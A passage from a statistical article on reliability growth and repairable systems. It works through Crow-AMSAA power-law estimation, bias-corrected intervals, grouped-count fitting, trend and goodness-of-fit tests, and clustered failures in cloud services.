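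The model also needs the conditions of use to stay the same. The panel describes a system tested first at low temperatures and then at high ones. Engineers remove the faults that cold exposes, which improves the design, yet the failure rate may rise in the second test because heat exposes other faults. Moving from a laboratory to the field can have the same effect, and so can adding new software modules midway. The handbook requires testing to resemble the intended use, and the panel mentions a 2008 method of Crow's for checking the mix of uses at set points during a test. This check helps if the hours were merely out of proportion, but it cannot make one curve fit two different environments.

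Temporary fixes cause a different error. If a technician cures a fault on the prototype in a way that will not go into production, the growth slope includes an improvement that customers will never receive. The formula also has no term for engineering effort, so it does not reflect the change in the supply of fixes when managers move half the engineers to another project.

Extrapolation depends on all these premises holding beyond the data. The handbook allows analysts to extend the curve if test conditions and engineering effort stay at their present levels and no large group of fixes is waiting. According to the British manual, the main value of any growth model is in forecasting the MTBF that a planned program can achieve, and later monitoring it. The manual defends Duane's curve on the grounds that growth often does not level off for several thousand hours, if it levels off at all.

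### The National Academies panel's verdict

The National Research Council panel judged the models separately for each purpose and found them reasonable for planning, provided planners choose parameters that similar systems have achieved. It reasoned that no planning method is clearly better, because so little is known about a system before development.

The panel also accepted growth models for tracking, provided analysts check the assumptions. But it suspected that the models often only fit a curve to the data, and it doubted that in those cases they would do clearly better than ordinary regression or time-series methods. It objected that hours on test often predict reliability poorly and that the models generally don't account for the circumstances of each test.

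The panel was much more critical of forecasting. It did not support using the models to predict when a system would reach a required reliability, or how reliable it would be at a given date, unless someone had comprehensively validated them for that purpose. It expected that such validation would regularly show that the models cannot predict beyond the very near future.

That expectation is a judgment that was not tested on past programs, and it conflicts with the British manual's confidence in forecasting. The panel's reasoning is still persuasive for distant forecasts. A curve that fits well during a test shows that one combination of effort, use and faults produced steady growth, and a forecast assumes that the combination will last. That assumption is often fair for the next few weeks of an unchanged program.

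### An improving design and an aging machine

The growth model and the minimal-repair model share one formula. In a growth test, t is the total operating time on a design that engineers keep changing, while in the field it is the age of one machine. ReliaSoft gives minimal repair as the practical basis of the field model.

This difference affects how operating time is counted. In growth testing, the hours run by all prototypes are added together, because a fault found on one leads to a fix on all of them. Two prototypes that have each run 100 hours therefore put the design at 200 hours. Two machines that have each been in service for 100 hours are still only 100 hours old, and adding their hours would double their apparent age.

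The constant failure rate that engineers assume once growth testing ends does not suit a machine that keeps aging. For the deteriorating system with λ = 0.01 and β = 1.5, the intensity at hour 100 is 0.15 per hour. Holding it constant gives 15 expected failures in the next 100 hours, while continued aging gives 18.3.

β therefore has a different meaning in each case. In a growth test it reflects how quickly engineers find and remove faults, and it can change when the team does. In the field it reflects how the machine's parts age. The choice of an overhaul interval requires the second kind of β. A list of failure times does not show which kind an analyst has estimated, so the analyst also needs a record of what people did to the system after each failure.

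An online service is closer to the growth case, since its operators change it continually. But it has no end of testing after which its failure rate can be assumed constant, and changes that remove faults can also add new ones.

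## Estimating the parameters from failure times and from counts

For the ten failures of NIST's prototype, a least-squares line on a Duane plot gave a β of 0.39, while NIST's formula gave 0.48. That formula comes from maximum likelihood, which uses the probability of the whole failure record under Crow's Poisson model. The same probability can also be used to estimate the likely error in the result and to fit the model to monthly totals when nobody recorded the exact failure times.

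### The likelihood of a failure record

Suppose an operator watches a system from time 0 to a time T chosen in advance and records n failures, at times t₁ to tₙ. The system fails in a short slice Δt around tᵢ with probability u(tᵢ)Δt, and the probability that it fails at no other time is exp(−Λ(T)). Multiplying these together and dropping the factors of Δt, which do not involve the parameters, gives the likelihood:

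L(λ, β) = u(t₁)u(t₂)…u(tₙ) exp(−Λ(T)) = λ^n β^n (t₁t₂…tₙ)^(β−1) exp(−λT^β).

Its logarithm is easier to maximize:

ln L = n ln λ + n ln β + (β − 1) Σ ln tᵢ − λT^β.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives n/λ = T^β. With a hat to mark an estimate, this is

λ̂ = n/T^β̂.

The fitted expected count at time T therefore always equals the observed count n. The derivative with respect to β is n/β + Σ ln tᵢ − λT^β ln T. At the maximum λT^β equals n, so setting this to zero gives n/β = n ln T − Σ ln tᵢ, or

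β̂ = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ).

Early failures make the sum large and β̂ small. Late failures add almost nothing to the sum, so β̂ is large when most failures occur near the end of the record.

### The ten failures worked through

For the prototype, T is 1,500 hours. The ten values of ln(1500/tᵢ) are 5.70, 3.62, 3.55, 2.15, 1.35, 0.75, 0.70, 0.63, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to 18.61 before rounding. So β̂ = 10/18.61 = 0.537 and λ̂ = 10/1500^0.537 = 0.197.

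The estimated intensity at the end of the test is λ̂β̂T^(β̂−1), which simplifies to nβ̂/T. For the prototype this is 0.0036 failures per hour, an instantaneous MTBF of 279 hours.

The earliest failures affect β̂ the most. The three before hour 45 contribute 12.9 of the 18.61 total, and the last two contribute 0.16. If the engineers decided that the failure at hour 5 was an operator's mistake and removed it, β̂ would rise to 0.70. Removing the one at hour 1,478 would lower it only to 0.48. The counting rule and the clock therefore need the most care in a system's first days, which is a problem when records begin after the service did.

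### Why the estimate runs high

Chumnaul (2019), in *Inferences on the power-law process with applications to repairable systems*, derives the bias of β̂. The derivation uses the fact that, given the number of failures by time T, the unordered failure times of a Poisson process are independent draws from the distribution Λ(t)/Λ(T), which here is (t/T)^β. The probability that ln(T/t) exceeds y is the probability that t is below Te^(−y), which is e^(−βy). Each term of the sum is therefore exponential with mean 1/β.

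β̂ is too high on average because the sum of n such terms is in its denominator. The sum averages n/β, but the average of a reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of the average. With ten failures and a true β of 0.5, the sum averages 20, with a standard deviation of 6.3. A sum one standard deviation below average gives a β̂ of 0.73, and a sum one standard deviation above gives 0.38. These two estimates average 0.56. The exact average of β̂ is nβ/(n − 1), which is also 0.56 here, so β̂ is 11% too high on average with ten failures and 2% too high with 50.

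Replacing n by n − 1 in the numerator removes the bias. The corrected value for the prototype is 9/18.61, or 0.484, which is NIST's estimate. The MTBF becomes 310 hours.

The choice between 279 and the corrected figure of 310 depends on whether the analyst needs the intensity or the MTBF. The correction makes the estimated intensity correct on average, apart from a negligible error when failures are very few. But the MTBF is the reciprocal of the intensity, so averaging reciprocals again introduces a bias. For systems with ten expected failures, the uncorrected MTBF estimate averages about 13% above the true value, and the corrected one about 31% above. The corrected β is therefore better for forecasting expected failures, but there is no reason to prefer it for quoting an MTBF.

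Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty. NIST's approximate 80% interval for the prototype's MTBF at the end of the test is 158 to 549 hours.

### An exact interval for β

Each ln(T/tᵢ) is exponential with mean 1/β, so 2β times the sum of these terms has a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, whatever the values of the parameters. The sum equals n/β̂, so 2β times the sum is 2nβ/β̂.

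With ten failures there are 20 degrees of freedom, and a chi-squared variable lies between 9.59 and 34.17 with probability 95%. So

9.59 ≤ 2β × 18.61 ≤ 34.17,

and dividing through by 37.23 gives a 95% confidence interval for β from 0.26 to 0.92. The interval is exact at any sample size if the power law holds. It also contains both estimates from the Duane plot and both versions of the likelihood estimate, so ten failures cannot settle which is nearest the truth.

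Each end of the interval is β̂ times a factor that depends only on the number of failures. For β̂ = 0.8, which indicates modest improvement, the ends are as follows.

| Failures | Interval as multiples of β̂ | 95% interval if β̂ = 0.8 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 to 2.05 | 0.26 to 1.64 | 1.38 |
| 16 | 0.57 to 1.55 | 0.46 to 1.24 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.74 to 1.30 | 0.59 to 1.04 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.87 to 1.14 | 0.69 to 0.91 | 0.22 |

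Halving the width of the confidence interval for β takes roughly four times as many failures. If the estimate is 0.8, the interval excludes 1 only after about 70 failures, and a reliable service may need many years to fail that often.

A Bayesian analysis can produce the same numbers. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes the analyst's beliefs about β before seeing the data, and updates it with the likelihood. With a prior density proportional to 1/β, the middle 95% of the updated distribution for the prototype runs from 0.26 to 0.92. *Objective Bayesian Inference for Repairable System Subject to Competing Risks* estimates β by the peak of the updated distribution, which equals the bias-corrected value.

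Chumnaul notes that no exact confidence interval exists for the scale parameter λ when β is unknown, and gives several approximations. One of them, applied to the prototype as if its record ended at the tenth failure, gives an interval from 0.015 to 2.4 around an estimate of 0.19. The interval is wide because λ is the expected number of failures in the first hour, and estimating it requires extrapolating back along a curve whose exponent is also uncertain. The expected number of failures over the whole test is estimated much more precisely, at ten with a standard error of about three.

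### Records that end at a failure

Some tests end at a failure instead of at a preset time, and an analysis prompted by an outage that has just happened in effect does the same. The likelihood then covers the time up to tₙ, and the formulas for β̂ and λ̂ keep their form with tₙ in place of T.

The uncertainty is greater, though, because the last term of the sum, ln(tₙ/tₙ), is always zero. Only n − 1 terms carry information, so the chi-squared variable has 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom. The average of β̂ is nβ/(n − 2), and the unbiased estimate is n − 2 divided by the sum. If the prototype's test had stopped at hour 1,478, β̂ would be 0.541, the corrected value 0.433, and the interval 0.22 to 0.85. *Random sets and exact confidence regions* (2013) derives the same exact interval from a different theory of inference.

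The program described in ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* reports the uncorrected β̂ by default, whereas NIST's formulas always apply the correction. Two engineers could therefore report MTBFs of 279 and 310 hours for the same machine without either making a mistake. ReliaSoft's example can be used to check other code. Its 22 failures, the last at hour 620, give a β̂ of 0.614 and an MTBF of 46 hours.

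The Department of Defense handbook gives an example with 45 failures of two prototypes in 300 hours, a β̂ of 0.826 and an MTBF of 8.07 hours, with a 90% interval from 5.7 to 11.9 hours. But its printed list of failure times has only 27 entries, which give a β̂ of 0.72 and an MTBF of 15.5 hours.

### Fitting counts per interval

Many service records contain only the number of incidents in each month or quarter. Let the periods end at times x₁, x₂, …, x_K, with x₀ = 0, and let nᵢ be the count in period i. Under the power law, each count is an independent Poisson variable with mean λ(xᵢ^β − xᵢ₋₁^β). Maximizing the product of the K Poisson probabilities gives λ̂ = n/x_K^β̂, as before, where n is the total count, and β̂ is the value that satisfies

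Σ nᵢ [ (xᵢ^β ln xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁^β ln xᵢ₋₁) / (xᵢ^β − xᵢ₋₁^β) − ln x_K ] = 0,

with x₀^β ln x₀ taken as zero. The equation has no closed solution, but a spreadsheet can solve it by trial.

This equation can be rearranged into the earlier formula, n/β = Σ ln(T/t), with each unknown ln(T/t) replaced by its average over the period in which the failure occurred, calculated from the fitted curve.

The prototype's counts in its three 500-hour blocks were 5, 3 and 2. The unit of time does not affect β, so we can set the block ends to 1, 2 and 3. The left side of the equation is 1.92 at β = 0.5 and −0.91 at β = 0.7. It crosses zero at about β = 0.62, which gives an instantaneous MTBF of 242 hours at hour 1,500.

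The Department of Defense handbook favors an MTBF for the whole last period, calculated as the period's length divided by its expected number of failures. For the prototype, this is 500/2.22, or 225 hours. In the handbook's example, mechanics inspected an aircraft every 20 flight hours and found 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures at five successive inspections. These counts give a β̂ of 0.753 and an MTBF of 2.6 hours in the last period.

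### What grouping loses

The estimate rose from 0.54 to 0.62 because the counts don't record how early the first failures came. The five failures in the first block contribute 16.4 to the exact sum but 13.6 in the grouped formula, which treats each one as an average failure for that block.

Grouping the failures into three counts reduces precision more than it changes the estimate. Under the fitted curve, the standard error of β̂ is about 0.28 from the three counts and 0.20 from the ten exact times, so grouping loses about half the information about β. An approximate 95% interval from the counts runs from 0.07 to 1.17, so a constant rate (β = 1) cannot be ruled out from the counts alone.

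Nearly all of the information lost by using counts is lost in the first block. The estimate of β depends on the logarithm of time. On that scale the later blocks are short, so a count is enough to locate their failures quite well, but the first block is infinitely long because it starts at time zero. The share of information lost is therefore close to the share of failures expected in the first block, which for K equal blocks is K^(−β). For a β of 0.62, that is 51% with three blocks, 21% with 12 and 11% with 36. Three years of monthly counts are thus nearly as good as exact dates, but three annual totals are a poor substitute. If exact dates are available for only part of a record, they help most when they cover the first period.

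With very few intervals, the boundaries also matter. For two intervals, the estimate is β̂ = ln(n/n₁)/ln(x₂/x₁). Splitting the prototype's test at hour 500 gives 0.63, and splitting it at hour 750, where the counts are 7 and 3, gives 0.51. The handbook requires at least three intervals, with failures in at least two. If every failure fell in the first interval, the likelihood would keep rising as β approached zero, and there would be no estimate.

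### One total cannot give two parameters

A single total is the extreme case of grouped data. If we know only that the prototype failed ten times in 1,500 hours, then any β fits perfectly with λ = 10/1500^β, so we cannot estimate β from the total alone.

| β | λ | Probability of exactly ten failures | MTBF at hour 1,500 | Expected failures in the next 1,500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 12.5% | 300 hours | 4.1 |
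| 1 | 0.0067 | 12.5% | 150 hours | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.00017 | 12.5% | 100 hours | 18.3 |

Writing the likelihood in terms of β and the expected total α = λT^β makes the reason plain. As *Objective Bayesian Inference for Repairable System Subject to Competing Risks* shows, the likelihood is then a product of two separate factors:

β^n exp(−nβ/β̂) × α^n exp(−α).

The total n determines α. Apart from the number of failures it is based on, β̂ contains all the information about β, and computing it requires the failure times. Estimating β from a single total therefore requires an additional assumption, which the insurance paper made for its three cloud services.

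### Several systems, several causes

One system seldom fails often enough to give a precise estimate of β, but the analyst can pool failures from similar systems. If each machine has its own λ but all have the same β, every ln(T/t) is still exponential with mean 1/β, where T and t refer to the machine that failed. The estimate of β is then the total number of failures divided by the sum of these terms over all machines. The chi-squared interval is the same as before, with the total number of failures in place of n.

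ReliaSoft's *Repairable Systems Analysis Reference Example* reprints simulated data that Crow used in 1974. The data cover three systems, which had 10, 15 and 11 failures in 200 hours each. Separate fits give β̂ values of 0.51, 0.57 and 0.89, and the interval for the last runs from 0.44 to 1.48. The pooled estimate is 0.61, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.83.

Times here are the ages of individual machines, whereas a growth test uses their combined operating hours. The choice doesn't affect β for machines that start and stop together, because multiplying both T and t by the number of machines leaves their ratio unchanged. It matters when the machines enter service at different dates.

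Pooling failures with different causes is riskier. *Objective Bayesian Inference for Repairable System Subject to Competing Risks* prints the record of a sugarcane harvester that ran day and night for 254 days and failed 48 times. The likelihood formula gives these estimates:

| Cause | Failures | β̂ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 10 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.95 |
| Engine | 24 | 1.09 | 0.70 to 1.57 |
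| Elevator | 14 | 1.33 | 0.73 to 2.11 |
| All | 48 | 0.95 | 0.70 to 1.24 |

The harvester as a whole seems to have had no trend in its failure rate. Electrical failures became rarer, while the estimated β for the elevator suggests wear, although its interval includes 1. A sum of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law, and the cause with the largest β eventually accounts for most failures. Over another 254 days of the same work, the single fit predicts 45 failures and the three separate fits predict 53. The difference is well within the uncertainty of either prediction, but it would grow with a longer forecast.

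### The Los Alamos computers

A compromise between fitting every system separately and giving them all one β is to treat the β values of similar systems as draws from a common distribution. Suppose experience with similar machines suggests that β averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A gamma distribution with these values has the same effect as 16 extra failures whose logarithms sum to 20. The prototype's estimate becomes (10 + 16)/(18.61 + 20), or 0.67, compared with 0.54 from its own data alone. The common distribution has less effect on systems with more data, so a machine with 200 failures and the same β̂ would move only to 0.55.

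In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the mean and spread of the common distribution are unknowns too, and the analyst estimates them from the systems along with everything else. Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, describe such a model for a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that consists of 48 very similar computers. The data are the number of failures of each computer in each month. The intensity for one computer, in a form that Ryan and Reese introduced in 2005, is

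u(t) = (φ/η)(t/η)^(φ−1) + ρ,

where φ is Crow's β, η is the scale in units of time, and ρ is a constant floor like the one that Jones adds. In a month of length m that begins at age a, the expected count is ((a + m)/η)^φ − (a/η)^φ + ρm, and the likelihood is a product of Poisson probabilities, as for any grouped data.

Each of the 48 computers has its own φ, η and ρ, so the model has 144 parameters for individual computers. The values of φ come from one gamma distribution, those of η from a second, and those of ρ from a third. The means and standard deviations of these three distributions also have prior distributions. There is no formula for the estimates in a model of this size, so analysts draw a large random sample from the joint distribution of all the parameters given the data.

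The sample can be used directly to estimate the reliability of the whole machine. A job that runs on all 48 computers finishes only if none of them fails, so its chance of success is the product of the 48 computers' chances of surviving the job. If every computer failed once per 1,000 hours, a six-hour job would finish 75% of the time, and at once per 2,000 hours, 87%. Wilson and colleagues calculate this probability for a six-hour job with each draw of the parameters, then plot the median and a 90% band against the machine's age. The median and both edges of the band rise, which means the supercomputer was improving. Their printed formula for the chance that a single computer survives an interval has a stray "1 −" in front, so it gives the chance of failure instead, but their formula for the whole machine is right.

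The model's weak point is its assumption that the 48 computers are alike. Computer 21 failed considerably more often than the rest and differed from them in structure and use. Including it in the common distribution increases the estimated spread, so the estimates for the other 47 draw less on each other's data. It also pulls computer 21's own estimates toward a group to which it may not belong. An analyst who knows of such a difference in advance can give that computer its own prior or leave it out.

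Forty-eight systems are also enough to show how much systems vary. Data from three or four cloud providers give very little information about the spread between them, so the analyst's prior distribution for that spread will largely determine how far each provider's estimated β moves toward the others.

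## Testing for a trend and checking the fit

Maximum likelihood gives a β for any list of failure times, even if the system does not follow a power law. The estimate is meaningful only if the failure rate is changing, if it changes as a power of time, and if failures occur independently. A record can meet one of these conditions and violate another.

Analysts often treat testing for a trend and checking the fit as one step. Minitab's help page *What is a trend test?* advises users who reject a constant-rate Poisson process to conclude that there is a trend and to fit a model such as the power law. But a system without a trend can fail a test for a constant-rate Poisson process, and a trend need not follow a power law.

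### Two tests for a changing rate

If a system fails n times by time T at a constant Poisson rate, its failure times fall over the record like n points chosen at random. The Laplace test compares their average with the midpoint of the record. Its statistic is

L = (Σ tᵢ − nT/2) / (T√(n/12)),

which has approximately a standard normal distribution if the rate is constant. According to Kvaløy and Lindqvist (1998), in *TTT-based tests for trend in repairable systems data*, the approximation is good from three failures upward. The ten failure times of NIST's prototype add up to 5,683 hours, compared with an expected 7,500, so L = −1,817/1,369 = −1.33. The 5% test requires a value beyond ±1.96, so it does not reject a constant rate.

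A negative L means that failures came early, as in an improving system. NIST instead associates high values with improvement, which would mislead anyone using the formula above.

The MIL-HDBK-189 test, named after the Department of Defense handbook, uses logarithms of the failure times:

M = 2 Σ ln(T/tᵢ).

If the rate is constant, M has exactly a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The prototype's value is 37.2, above the 5% limit of 34.2, so this test does reject a constant rate. Equivalently, the 95% interval for β, 0.26 to 0.92, excludes 1.

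The tests disagree because they weight the same failures differently. The Laplace test weights each failure by its distance from the midpoint. The three failures before hour 45 contribute −2,162 hours to the numerator, and the two after hour 1,200 offset more than half of that by adding 1,277. The MIL-HDBK-189 test, like the estimate of β, depends mostly on the earliest failures, and those three supply 25.8 of the total M of 37.2. Without the failure at hour 5, M would be 25.8 against a limit of 31.5, and neither test would reject.

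Each weighting suits a particular kind of trend. The MIL-HDBK-189 test is the best at detecting a power law, in which the intensity changes by a fixed percentage each time the system's age doubles. The Laplace test is the best at detecting a log-linear intensity,

u(t) = exp(a + bt),

which changes by a fixed percentage per hour. NIST calls this the exponential law. If b is negative, the expected number of failures over all time is finite.

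A maximum-likelihood fit of the log-linear model to the prototype data gives an intensity that starts at one failure per 77 hours and halves about every 690 hours. This model predicts 0.6 failures in the first 45 hours and the power law predicts 1.5, but the prototype had three. The log-linear model also predicts only 2.8 more failures after hour 1,500, however long the machine runs, while the power law predicts about four in the next 1,500 hours alone. NIST suggests choosing the model with the larger maximized likelihood if both have the same number of parameters and nothing else favors either. The power law's maximized likelihood is about 4.5 times as large, which is only modest evidence in its favor.

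Kvaløy and Lindqvist simulated 10,000 failure records for most settings and found that each test did best against the trend it was meant to detect. An analyst should therefore choose one test before seeing the data. Running both and reporting whichever one rejects raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

When failures are few, a test that does not reject a constant rate is also weak evidence that the rate is constant. With ten failures, the MIL-HDBK-189 test rejects a constant rate only about 25% of the time if the true β is 0.7, and about 65% of the time if it is 0.5. Following Minitab's advice to prefer the constant-rate model whenever the test fails to reject it would often mean missing a real improvement.

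### The total-time-on-test plot

Both tests are designed to detect a rate that only rises or only falls, but a plot can reveal other patterns. For a single system, the total-time-on-test plot shows the fraction of the record that has elapsed at each failure, tᵢ/T, against the fraction of failures so far, i/n. The points lie near the diagonal if the rate is constant, curve below it if the rate falls, and curve above it if the rate rises. A bathtub-shaped rate, which falls, levels off and then rises, produces an S-shaped curve.

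All ten of the prototype's points lie below the diagonal. The third failure, at hour 43, is at 0.3 on the horizontal axis and 0.03 on the vertical, and the sixth is at 0.6 and 0.47.

The Anderson-Darling trend test turns this plot into a number. It adds up the squared distance between the plot and the diagonal, with extra weight near both ends, and so it can detect a rate that changes direction. With uᵢ = tᵢ/T, the statistic is

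A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1)[ln uᵢ + ln(1 − uₙ₊₁₋ᵢ)],

and values above 2.49 reject a constant rate at 5%. The prototype's value is 2.16. In Kvaløy and Lindqvist's simulations, this test had the highest power against all 12 bathtub shapes they tried, while losing little against steady trends.

For several systems, the vertical axis shows the operating time that all of them had accumulated by a given age, as a fraction of their total. If one machine runs for 200 hours and another for 100, a failure at age 150 is at (150 + 100)/300, or 0.83. This pooling assumes that the machines have the same failure rate at the same age. If an analyst observes a good machine only when it is young and a bad one only when it is old, the pooled plot will show deterioration even if neither machine changes. In one set of simulations with unequal but constant rates, pooled tests with a nominal 5% error rate rejected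 more than 10% of the time. It is safer to calculate M for each system separately, then add the values and their degrees of freedom.

### Rejection without a trend

All three tests compare the record with a constant-rate Poisson process. A renewal process has no trend either, but the times between its failures need not be exponentially distributed. As Lindqvist points out, a rejection therefore shows only that the process is not a constant-rate Poisson process.

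In a long record from a renewal process, the standard deviation of the Laplace statistic is approximately the coefficient of variation of the gaps, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. This coefficient is 1 for exponential gaps. When there is no trend, the test rejects about 19% of the time if the coefficient is 1.5 and about 33% if it is 2. A few very long gaps at one end of a record can look like a trend. If the gaps are very regular, with a coefficient of 0.5, the statistic varies little and the test can miss a real trend.

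The Lewis-Robinson test corrects for this by dividing L by the estimated coefficient of variation. The prototype's gaps have a mean of 148 hours and a standard deviation of 163, so the coefficient is 1.10 and the statistic is −1.33/1.10 = −1.20. In *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2019) extend the idea to records that end at a preset time. They also derive a generalized Anderson-Darling test by dividing A² by the square of the coefficient.

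An earlier version of that paper (2018) reports simulations of 100,000 trend-free records for each setting, with gaps either more or less variable than exponential ones. The corrected tests mostly rejected at close to the intended 5% rate, though slightly too often for small samples with regular gaps. Against a falling power-law trend, the generalized Anderson-Darling test had the highest power.

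NIST's reverse arrangement test avoids the issue by using only the order of the gaps. It counts the pairs in which the later gap is longer. Under any renewal process every ordering is equally likely, so the later gap should be longer in half the pairs on average. The prototype has 33 such pairs out of 45. If there is no trend, the probability of a count at least that high is about 3.6%.

| Test | Process rejected | Prototype's value | Two-sided 5% limits | Rejects? |
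|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-HDBK-189 | Constant-rate Poisson | 37.2 | 9.6 and 34.2 | Yes |
| Laplace | Constant-rate Poisson | −1.33 | ±1.96 | No |
| Anderson-Darling | Constant-rate Poisson | 2.16 | 2.49 | No |
| Lewis-Robinson | Renewal | −1.20 | ±1.96 | No |
| Generalized Anderson-Darling | Renewal | 1.77 | 2.49 | No |
| Reverse arrangement | Renewal | 33 | 11 and 34 | No |

Because the engineers were removing faults, a one-sided test for improvement is reasonable, and the reverse arrangement test then also rejects the hypothesis of no trend. The evidence for a trend in the prototype is therefore fairly good, but it depends partly on knowing what the engineers did.

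Correcting for how much the gaps vary can also reveal a trend that the Laplace test misses. The 2018 version includes data on a recurring pattern of movement in the small bowel, recorded in 19 people. The gaps were regular, with a coefficient of variation of 0.53. The Laplace statistic was 1.95, just short of significance, but the Lewis-Robinson statistic was 3.67.

Regular gaps between failures also distort the estimate of β. Lindqvist fitted the same data with a trend-renewal process, which combines a power-law trend with gaps that need not be exponential, and obtained an exponent of 1.14. The power-law Poisson model gave 1.45 because it can fit the regularity only through the trend.

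### Whether the trend is a power law

Once there is evidence of a trend, the next step is to check its shape. If the power law holds, the values (tᵢ/T)^β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér-von Mises test measures how far they are from an even spread:

C² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(tᵢ/T)^β̄ − (2i − 1)/(2n)]²,

where β̄ is the bias-corrected estimate, 0.484 for the prototype. A large C² counts against the power law.

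Standard tables for C² assume that β is known in advance. An estimated β brings the curve closer to the data, so C² tends to be smaller and the limit must be lower. Clark (1977), in *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for a Class of Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, recalculated the limits because some of Crow's earlier limits were inaccurate, using 150,000 simulated records for each sample size. Clark notes that Darling had shown the limits do not depend on the true β, so one table serves for every power law. For large samples the 5% limit is about 0.22, compared with 0.46 in the standard tables. An analyst who used the standard limit would accept many power laws that do not fit.

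The prototype's C² is 0.054, well below the limit of about 0.21 for ten failures. The power law therefore fits, but with so few failures other curves would too.

The failure record of a load-haul-dump machine in a Swedish mine passes the trend tests but fails this check. Kvaløy and Lindqvist reprint its 36 failures in 2,000 hours, which number 10, 5, 8 and 13 in successive 500-hour blocks. The Laplace statistic is 0.6 and M is 80.5, well within its limits of 50.4 and 97.4, so neither test finds a trend. The power-law fit gives a bias-corrected β of 0.87, which suggests slight improvement, but C² is 0.34, far above the limit. The machine improved at first and then deteriorated, so an owner who relied on the fitted β would have wrongly expected improvement in the second half.

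Kvaløy and Lindqvist detected this pattern with an extended Lewis-Robinson test, which checks for opposite trends before and after a chosen point in the record, in their case the midpoint. The stated error rate holds only if the analyst chooses the point before looking at the data, for instance from a known change in operations.

When only failure counts are available, the analyst can compare them with the counts expected under the fitted model. For the aircraft in the Department of Defense handbook, the fitted power law gives expected counts of 14.6, 10.0, 8.8, 8.1 and 7.6 for the five periods, and mechanics found 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures. Squaring each difference, dividing by the expected count and adding the results gives 5.5. Five counts and two fitted parameters leave three degrees of freedom, for which the 5% critical value of chi-squared is 7.8, so the fit is acceptable.

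The same calculation gives a rough measure of excess variance. Dividing 5.5 by the three degrees of freedom gives 1.8, compared with an average of about 1 for independent failures. A value well above 1 can mean that the curve has the wrong shape or that failures come in groups, but the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

### Clustered failures

The model is hardest to apply when one fault causes many recorded failures. The Department of Defense handbook assumes that only one failure can happen at any instant and that counts in separate intervals are independent. Cloud computing routinely violates the first assumption because one physical host runs several virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent, and they all fail together if the host crashes.

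Microsoft's Azure cloud service counts such events directly. *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison* (Pandey, Dang et al., 2019) defines the rate as the number of reboots and other interruptions that a customer can expect from 100 virtual machines in a year. It is calculated by dividing the number of interruptions by the machines' total running time. Engineers use it to decide whether a software update has made machines fail more often, by comparing machines that received the update with those that did not.

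Suppose two groups have the same running time, and the updated group has 20 interruptions to the other's 10. If interruptions are independent and the underlying rates are equal, a split at least that unfavorable to the update has a probability of 4.9%. But if the 30 interruptions came from three host crashes, each taking down ten virtual machines, the split is really 2 to 1, and the probability of one at least that unfavorable is 50%.

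In *Breaking Hypothesis Testing for Failure Rates*, Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020) examine how the Poisson test performs on data that are not Poisson. They consider a compound Poisson process, in which each event brings a random number of failures, and a negative binomial process, in which the underlying rate varies randomly. They found that the Poisson test did about as well on negative binomial data as a test designed for such data, and that in one compound Poisson case it made fewer errors than when its assumptions held.

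This is less reassuring for estimating β. Pandey and colleagues judged the test by its trade-off between false alarms and missed regressions, and showed that replacing its assumed distribution with any other moves the threshold but leaves the trade-off unchanged. Azure could set a suitable threshold from past updates, but a 95% interval for β has no such adjustment and is right only if the assumed variance is right.

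Suppose a service log has 48 entries and gives a β̂ of 0.75. The usual 95% interval is 0.55 to 0.98, which indicates improvement. If the entries came from 16 faults that each produced three almost simultaneous failures, β̂ would be the same, but the correct interval would be the one for 16 failures, 0.43 to 1.16, which includes 1 and so no longer indicates improvement. At a constant fault rate, clusters of three would make the nominal 5% test reject about 26% of the time. Tola and colleagues tested 106 cloud services. Under these conditions, that many services would produce about 27 false trends instead of five.

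Clusters of unequal size inflate the variance more than equal clusters with the same mean size. If each fault produces K failures, the variance of the count is E[K²]/E[K] times its mean. A log with 18 isolated failures and two faults that produced 11 failures each has 40 entries, but its estimate of β is about as uncertain as one from six independent failures, because 22 of the entries fall at two times.

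If the operator knows the cause of each failure, the best remedy is to merge the entries that belong to one fault. The last example then has 20 events of equal weight, and the estimate is as precise as 20 independent failures allow. Without known causes, the analyst can merge failures that occur within a fixed time of each other, but this also merges some unrelated ones. Early failures in an improving system are naturally close together, so the method removes more of them and makes the improvement look smaller. For the prototype, merging failures less than 24 hours apart joins those at hours 40 and 43, which raises β̂ from 0.54 to 0.60 and lowers M to 30.1, just below the limit of 31.5.

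If merging is impossible, the analyst can widen the interval. The simplest method is to multiply the standard error by the square root of the excess-variance ratio. For the aircraft this factor is √1.8, or about 1.35, though five counts give only a crude estimate of the ratio. Another option is a negative binomial model, which keeps the power law for the expected count in each month but lets the actual count vary more than a Poisson count. Its variance is m + m²/k, where m is the mean and a smaller k means more variation. With a mean of 5 failures a month and k = 2.5, the variance is 15, three times the Poisson value.

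A fleet of similar systems allows another test for trend, because the differences between them show how variable the records are. The generalized Laplace test, from a 2012 paper by Lawless and colleagues, calculates Uⱼ = Σ tᵢ − nT/2 for each system j and divides the sum of these values by √ΣUⱼ². It does not assume Poisson counts, but it needs many systems that fail independently. Services in the same data center may not meet this condition.

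Clustering over longer periods is harder to correct. If an unstable component causes outages for six months of a two-year record, the monthly counts will be correlated, and a negative binomial model that treats them as independent will still give too narrow an interval. Lindqvist describes tests that resample whole blocks of consecutive gaps to preserve this correlation, but a two-year record contains few six-month blocks. Ascher and Feingold warned that an observer with a limited record cannot tell a lasting trend from part of a slow oscillation.

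## Software failures and the assumption of a fixed stock of faults

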